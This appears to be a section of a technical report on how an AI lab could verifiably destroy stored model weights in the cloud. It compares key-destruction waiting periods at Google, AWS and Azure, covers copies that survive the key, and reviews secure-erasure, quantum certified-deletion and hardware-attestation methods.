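### How long providers wait before destroying a key

A customer who destroys the wrong key can lose everything encrypted with it, so providers normally delay the destruction. During the delay, nobody can use the key to decrypt data, but someone with the right permissions can cancel the destruction and restore the key.

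| Key service | Default wait | Possible range | What may survive afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud KMS | 30 days | 1 to 120 days; from 0 for import-only keys | Key material, for up to 45 days |
| AWS KMS, standard keys | 30 days | 7 to 30 days, plus up to 24 hours | No figure given |
| AWS KMS, imported key material | None | None | The lab's own copy |
| Azure Key Vault, with purge protection | 90 days | 7 to 90 days | No figure given |

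The lab chooses Google's waiting period when it creates the key. Google Cloud's *Key version states* explains that customers can't change the period later, so a lab that accepts the default can't shorten it in an emergency. Comments in the sample code in Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* still refer to a 24-hour recovery period, presumably an old default. An engineer who relied on them would expect the key to be gone about a month before it was.

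Google also backs up the keys. It keeps hourly snapshots of the key database for four days and copies a full backup to disk and archival storage every day. It doesn't say how long it keeps the daily backups, but it says key material can remain in its systems for up to 45 days "from the scheduled destruction time", which apparently means from the end of the waiting period.

Google says it can use these leftover keys only to recover from a regional disaster, not to restore individual keys. If it rebuilt a region's key database from a backup, a key the lab had destroyed might temporarily become available again. Google doesn't describe what it would do in that case.

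On Amazon, the lab chooses the waiting period when it schedules the deletion, so it doesn't have to plan ahead. But keys with replicas in several regions take longer to delete, because the primary key's waiting period starts only after the last replica is deleted. The lab would wait at least 14 days with the shortest settings and about 60 days with the defaults.

A lab can avoid Amazon's wait by generating the key material itself and importing it. Sato gives a command that deletes imported material immediately. Anyone with another copy can import it again, so the lab also has to destroy its own. It should schedule deletion of Amazon's record of the key too. Amazon ties the encrypted data to that record, so once the record is gone, even a surviving copy of the material can't decrypt the data.

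Some labs may use AWS CloudHSM, which gives a customer its own cluster of key-storage hardware. Amazon tries to delete the key from the cluster but not from the cluster's backups. The lab has to find and delete every backup made since it created the key.

Closing an Amazon account makes the keys inaccessible but doesn't destroy them. Amazon says it deletes a key only after the customer has scheduled its deletion and the waiting period has passed.

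Microsoft's key service, Key Vault, has the longest default wait. In a July 2025 copy of its documentation, Microsoft says a customer can normally skip the wait by purging a deleted key, which destroys it at once. An optional setting called purge protection blocks this. Most Azure services that use customers' keys, including Azure Storage, require purge protection, so a lab that encrypts its checkpoints with its own key will usually have to wait. The lab chooses the length of the wait when it creates the vault and can't change it afterwards.

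Key destruction also leaves a better record than file deletion. Amazon writes one log entry when the customer schedules a key's deletion and another when it deletes the key. These entries are close to a deletion receipt, which providers don't offer for files. They are still only Amazon's own record, but they are dated and identify the key.

### Key destruction compared with Google's 180 days

Suppose a lab keeps a 14 TB checkpoint in Google Cloud Storage and decides on day 0 that the model is too dangerous to keep. It deletes the checkpoint and orders the master key destroyed. The table uses Google's published times and assumes the lab protected every copy with that key.

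| Who controls the key, and the waiting period | Last day a user could restore the key | Latest day Google could still have a usable key |
|---|---|---|
| Google, by default | Doesn't apply | 180, when the last backup should expire |
| Lab, longest wait | 120 | 165 |
| Lab, default wait | 30 | 75 |
| Lab, shortest standard wait | 1 | 46 |
| Lab, import-only key with no wait | 0 | 45 |
| Lab, key kept outside Google | 0 | 0, apart from cached keys |

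Even with the longest wait, destroying the key finishes 15 days sooner than the 180-day process. With the shortest standard wait, it finishes 134 days sooner. The import-only option saves only one more day, because key material can still remain in Google's systems for 45 days.

However, a customer-managed key may not bring the contractual deadline forward. Google treats key material as customer data, so the deletion clause in its data processing addendum presumably covers it. Under that clause, the 180 days start only when the customer can no longer recover the data. With the default wait, Google would have until day 210 to destroy the key, but only until day 187 to delete the checkpoint. The 45-day figure is only in Google's documentation.

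External keys can be faster to destroy, but a lab that needs speed may not want to follow Google's recommended order. Google advises customers to destroy Google's record of the key first and the external key afterwards. With a 30-day wait, the external key would exist for another month. The lab could presumably destroy the external key first and deal with Google's record later.

To get any of these times, the lab has to choose its key before it saves the first checkpoint. If it stores a checkpoint under Google's default key and later switches to its own, it has to rewrite the file. The old version then goes through the ordinary deletion process, and could remain in backups for up to 180 days.

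The lab also needs a separate key for each model so that it can destroy one without losing the others. Sato says Amazon charges about $1 per key per month in each region, which he considers a problem for a service with 100,000 users who each need a key. A lab with 1,000 checkpoints would pay about $1,000 a month for the keys, compared with $280,000 for storage at $280 per checkpoint.

Even a single key can have several versions. When a lab replaces the key material, a routine practice called *rotation*, Google uses the new version only for newly saved files. If the lab rotates the key during a training run, the earlier checkpoints depend on one version and the later ones on another, so the lab has to destroy both versions.

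### Copies that survive the key

Destroying the key affects only files that are still encrypted. While a model is training or answering questions, the chips need its weights in readable form. The lab has to stop every machine running the model, or the weights will remain in memory after the key is destroyed.

Disks that are still attached to a machine also stay readable after the master key is destroyed. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains this for EBS, Amazon's virtual disks. When a lab attaches an encrypted disk, Amazon uses the master key once to decrypt the disk's data key, then keeps the data key in the machine's Nitro hardware for as long as the disk is attached.

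If the lab destroys the master key while the disk is still attached, the machine can keep reading a checkpoint from it for weeks. Amazon removes the data key only when the lab detaches the disk, and after that nobody can attach it again. An intruder who controls the machine therefore has a reason to keep it running, and the lab should detach its disks when it destroys the key.

This can happen with external keys too. Amazon warns that some of its services briefly cache data keys, which continue to work until the cache expires or the customer shuts down the resource.

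Copies under other keys are a bigger problem, because the lab may not know about them. An engineer might have copied a checkpoint to a different bucket, or the training software might have written shards to a machine's internal drive. Each cloud provider also has its own key service, so if the lab trains on several clouds, destroying a key at Amazon doesn't affect a copy in Google's storage.

A provider could also have kept an unencrypted copy of the data. *AWS KMS XKS SoftHSM* (2026), a personal blog post about building an external key system, points out that Amazon could do this because it has to decrypt a file to deliver it to the customer. The post concludes that external keys don't protect against a malicious provider. Customers who don't trust their provider can encrypt files before uploading them, or not use the cloud.

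That advice works for an archive. But a lab that trains on rented chips has had readable weights on the provider's machines for weeks or months, so encrypting the final checkpoint doesn't protect against a copy someone made earlier. External keys still help in the more ordinary case where an honest provider fails to delete a backup and somebody later steals it.

### Destroying a key too soon

The speed of this method also makes it dangerous. If a lab destroys a key that still protects the checkpoints of a current model, the provider can't recover them, and the lab can lose months of training. Google also warns that destroying a key can break data retention rules. If a court has ordered the lab to preserve a model, destroying the key would probably count as destroying the model.

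A lab can't easily be sure that nobody needs a key. Amazon doesn't record which data a customer has encrypted with it, so the lab has to work this out from past usage. Google tracks which resources use a key, but warns that its checks can't guarantee that the key is no longer needed.

Google recommends disabling the key before destroying it, and watching the logs for programs that fail. If a program runs every quarter, the lab should keep the key disabled until the program has finished successfully. That could mean waiting three months, which is too long if the lab wants to destroy a dangerous model quickly.

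Disabling the key is useful in an emergency, though, because it stops new decryption and the lab can reverse it. A lab could disable the key in the first few minutes, stop the machines, check what else depends on the key, and then order its destruction. The weights would still be recoverable during the check, so the lab would have to limit who can re-enable the key.

External keys add a risk to everyday operations. Google Cloud's *Reference architectures for Cloud External Key Manager* describes an "explicit risk tradeoff" between reliability and data protection. Large training runs crash often, and the training software has to load a checkpoint after each crash. If the lab's key hardware is offline at that moment, thousands of expensive chips could sit idle until someone fixes it.

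Amazon tells most customers that these risks outweigh the security benefits, and Microsoft recommends external keys only where regulation or a contract requires them. Both companies have a commercial interest in this advice because they sell the alternative, but their concern about reliability is fair. A lab could limit the reliability risk by using external keys only for archived checkpoints and ordinary customer-managed keys for the current training run.

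### Why no message can prove deletion

Ordinary computer data, called *classical* to distinguish it from quantum data, can always be copied without leaving a trace, which limits what any provider can prove about deletion.

A provider's signed confirmation that it has deleted a checkpoint does not prove that no copy remains. A dishonest provider could copy the checkpoint to another disk before deleting the original and sending the confirmation. The lab could ask for logs or test whether the original file still opens, but the provider could give the same answers as an honest one.

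*Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022) calls it seemingly "hopeless" to force an untrusted device to delete classical data, and cryptographers generally start from this result. Encryption doesn't remove the problem, because the provider can copy the encrypted file and wait for the key to leak.

The provider could also have copied the key if its machines ever held it. A key is much easier to hide than a checkpoint. It is 32 bytes and fits in a short email, while an unexplained 14 TB file might show up in the provider's own storage accounts. Destroying the key therefore makes it easier for an honest provider to delete everything, but it may also make it easier for a dishonest one to cheat.

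A lab can avoid the problem only by changing one of the assumptions behind it. It can limit how much the provider's device can store, use data that nobody can copy, or use hardware that never releases the key.

### Proofs of secure erasure

A *proof of secure erasure* works by filling a device's memory completely, so that no old data can remain. Perito and Tsudik introduced the first software-only protocol for this in 2010, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025).

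In their protocol, a *verifier* directs a device, the *prover*, to erase its memory. The verifier sends random data exactly as large as that memory. The device then computes a short code, called an HMAC, from all of the data, using the last bits it received as the key. If the code is correct, the verifier accepts that the random data has overwritten everything the device held before.

The device receives the key last, so it needs space to store all the random data first. If it had the key from the start, it could process the data as it arrived, discard it, and keep its old files.

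*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) states the condition formally. At some point in the protocol, the verifier's data and the device's memory must be equal,

V_mem = P_mem,

and V_mem must be as large as all the memory on the device that can be written to. If the device has even a few hidden gigabytes, it can keep part of the old data there.

Sending so much random data is slow, so Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs published a variant in 2011 that sends only a short random value. The device has to expand that value into enough results to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for a few results at random and expects a quick answer, which the device shouldn't be able to give if it has stored something else.

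Until 2019, all of these software protocols also assumed that the device and the verifier were isolated. Otherwise, the device could send its old files to another computer or have that computer calculate the answers.

A cloud provider doesn't fit either assumption. It has enormous storage and can add more at any time, and all its machines are networked. To meet the formal condition, a lab would have to fill every drive the provider owns, including those with other customers' files. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) describes the classical protocols as giving only a limited form of deletion for this reason.

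A related method, *proof of space*, applies to powerful devices such as cloud servers. But it proves that a server has set aside a certain amount of storage, not that it has erased the rest. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) adds that existing versions need memory on the order of m log m to prove storage of size m. A large part of the memory might therefore keep its old contents.

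The original idea could still work for one rented machine if the lab knew exactly what hardware it contained and could cut it off from the network. Filling the 640 GB of memory on eight 80 GB chips would take about 51 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. The machine's drives would be harder to fill completely, because they can keep old data in spare space that the lab can't overwrite. Even a perfect result would cover only that machine from the moment the lab isolated it.

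### Certified deletion with quantum data

Under the no-cloning theorem, nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) presents a quantum encryption scheme in which the holder of an encrypted message can prove that it has given up any chance of reading the message.

In simplified form, the sender stores random bits in quantum particles, or *qubits*. It prepares each qubit in one of two ways, A or B, and keeps the choice secret. The A qubits hold the bits that encrypt the message, and the B qubits hold check bits.

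To delete the message, the holder measures every qubit with the measurement meant for type B and sends the results back. This gives the correct check bits but permanently destroys the information in the type A qubits. The sender compares the check bits with its own record.

Suppose the holder cheats by using the type A measurement on everything, so that it can read the message later. It then has to guess each check bit, and it will be right half the time. With 100 check bits, the chance of guessing them all is

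2⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻³¹

Once the holder has produced a valid deletion certificate, the holder can't read the message, even with the decryption key. Under the stronger definition in *Cryptography with Certified Deletion*, this remains true even if the holder has unlimited computing power.

*Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) suggests that a user could upload encrypted data to a quantum cloud server, later ask for its deletion, and receive a certificate. To store a lab's weights this way, the provider would need quantum storage that kept them intact for as long as the lab wanted them. In Broadbent and Islam's scheme, a 14 TB checkpoint would take at least one qubit for each of its 112 trillion bits, far more than any existing quantum computer has.

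*Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (September 2026) examines whether someone with only an ordinary computer can upload, check, retrieve and erase encrypted data on a quantum server. It also adds a way to retrieve the data while deleting it from the server. With this approach, the lab would no longer need quantum equipment, but the provider still would.

The certificate also offers no protection if the holder has already read the data. *Enhanced Security of Public Key Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2025) warns that a dishonest receiver who can decrypt the message may extract the secret first and still produce a valid certificate. Weights on a rented GPU are ordinary readable data, so a provider could copy them before anyone encoded them in a quantum state.

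*Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* proposes a way around this, in which a quantum server computes on data without decrypting it and then proves it deleted the data. If a lab could train a model this way, the provider would never see the unencrypted weights. But computing on encrypted data is already very slow on ordinary computers, and nobody has come close to training a frontier model like this.

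For stored checkpoints, a lab can already get much of the benefit of quantum deletion certificates by encrypting the weights before upload and later destroying its own key. The certificates would add protection if that key had leaked.

### Hardware attestation

With *attestation*, a chip signs a statement about the code it is running or the keys it holds. The chip's manufacturer usually provides a certificate for the signing key, so a customer can check that the statement came from a genuine chip. This gives the lab evidence that the encryption key never left the hardware and so could not have been copied, but it doesn't search for hidden copies.

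Microsoft's Azure Managed HSM gives each customer a separate part of a tamper-resistant device for storing keys. The customer can get cryptographic proof that the device generated a key and uses it only inside its protected hardware. Marvell makes the hardware, and the surrounding software runs in protected areas of Intel processors, using a technology called SGX. Microsoft says that even its staff with physical access to the machines can't read the keys.

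The lab then has to trust Marvell and Intel as well as Microsoft. A design flaw in either company's chips could let someone extract a key without affecting the signed statement, and anyone who stole a manufacturer's signing key could forge statements. This is still an improvement for a lab that mainly fears its cloud provider, because a dishonest provider would need a flaw in another company's hardware or that company's help.

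The attestation that Microsoft describes covers how the device created and uses the key, but not whether the key was destroyed. Backups are a smaller risk than with an ordinary key service, because Microsoft can't restore the device's contents without a *security domain*, a set of recovery data that the customer creates and keeps outside Microsoft's systems. A lab that deleted its key and then destroyed every copy of the security domain could probably make the old backups useless, but it would also lose its only way to recover the other keys on the device.

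None of this protects the weights once the key service has helped to decrypt them. The lab would also need attestation for the machines that train and run the model, including evidence that their software had never sent the weights anywhere else. The lab would have to start collecting that evidence before training, since a chip can't attest to something it wasn't set up to record.

*Zero-knowledge proofs* could reduce the need to trust hardware. They let someone prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data behind it. *ZK-APEX* (2025) applies them to *unlearning*, which changes a model's weights to remove the influence of certain training data, rather than deleting the weights themselves. With this method, a company can check that a user's device made the agreed changes to its personal version of a model, without seeing the weights or the user's data.

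The proof shows that the device produced the new weights correctly, but the device could still have the old ones. *ZK-APEX* therefore suggests that future work add hardware-assisted erasure to remove earlier versions of the model. A cloud provider could similarly prove that it had overwritten one copy of a checkpoint with zeros, but the proof would be just as valid if the provider had kept another copy.
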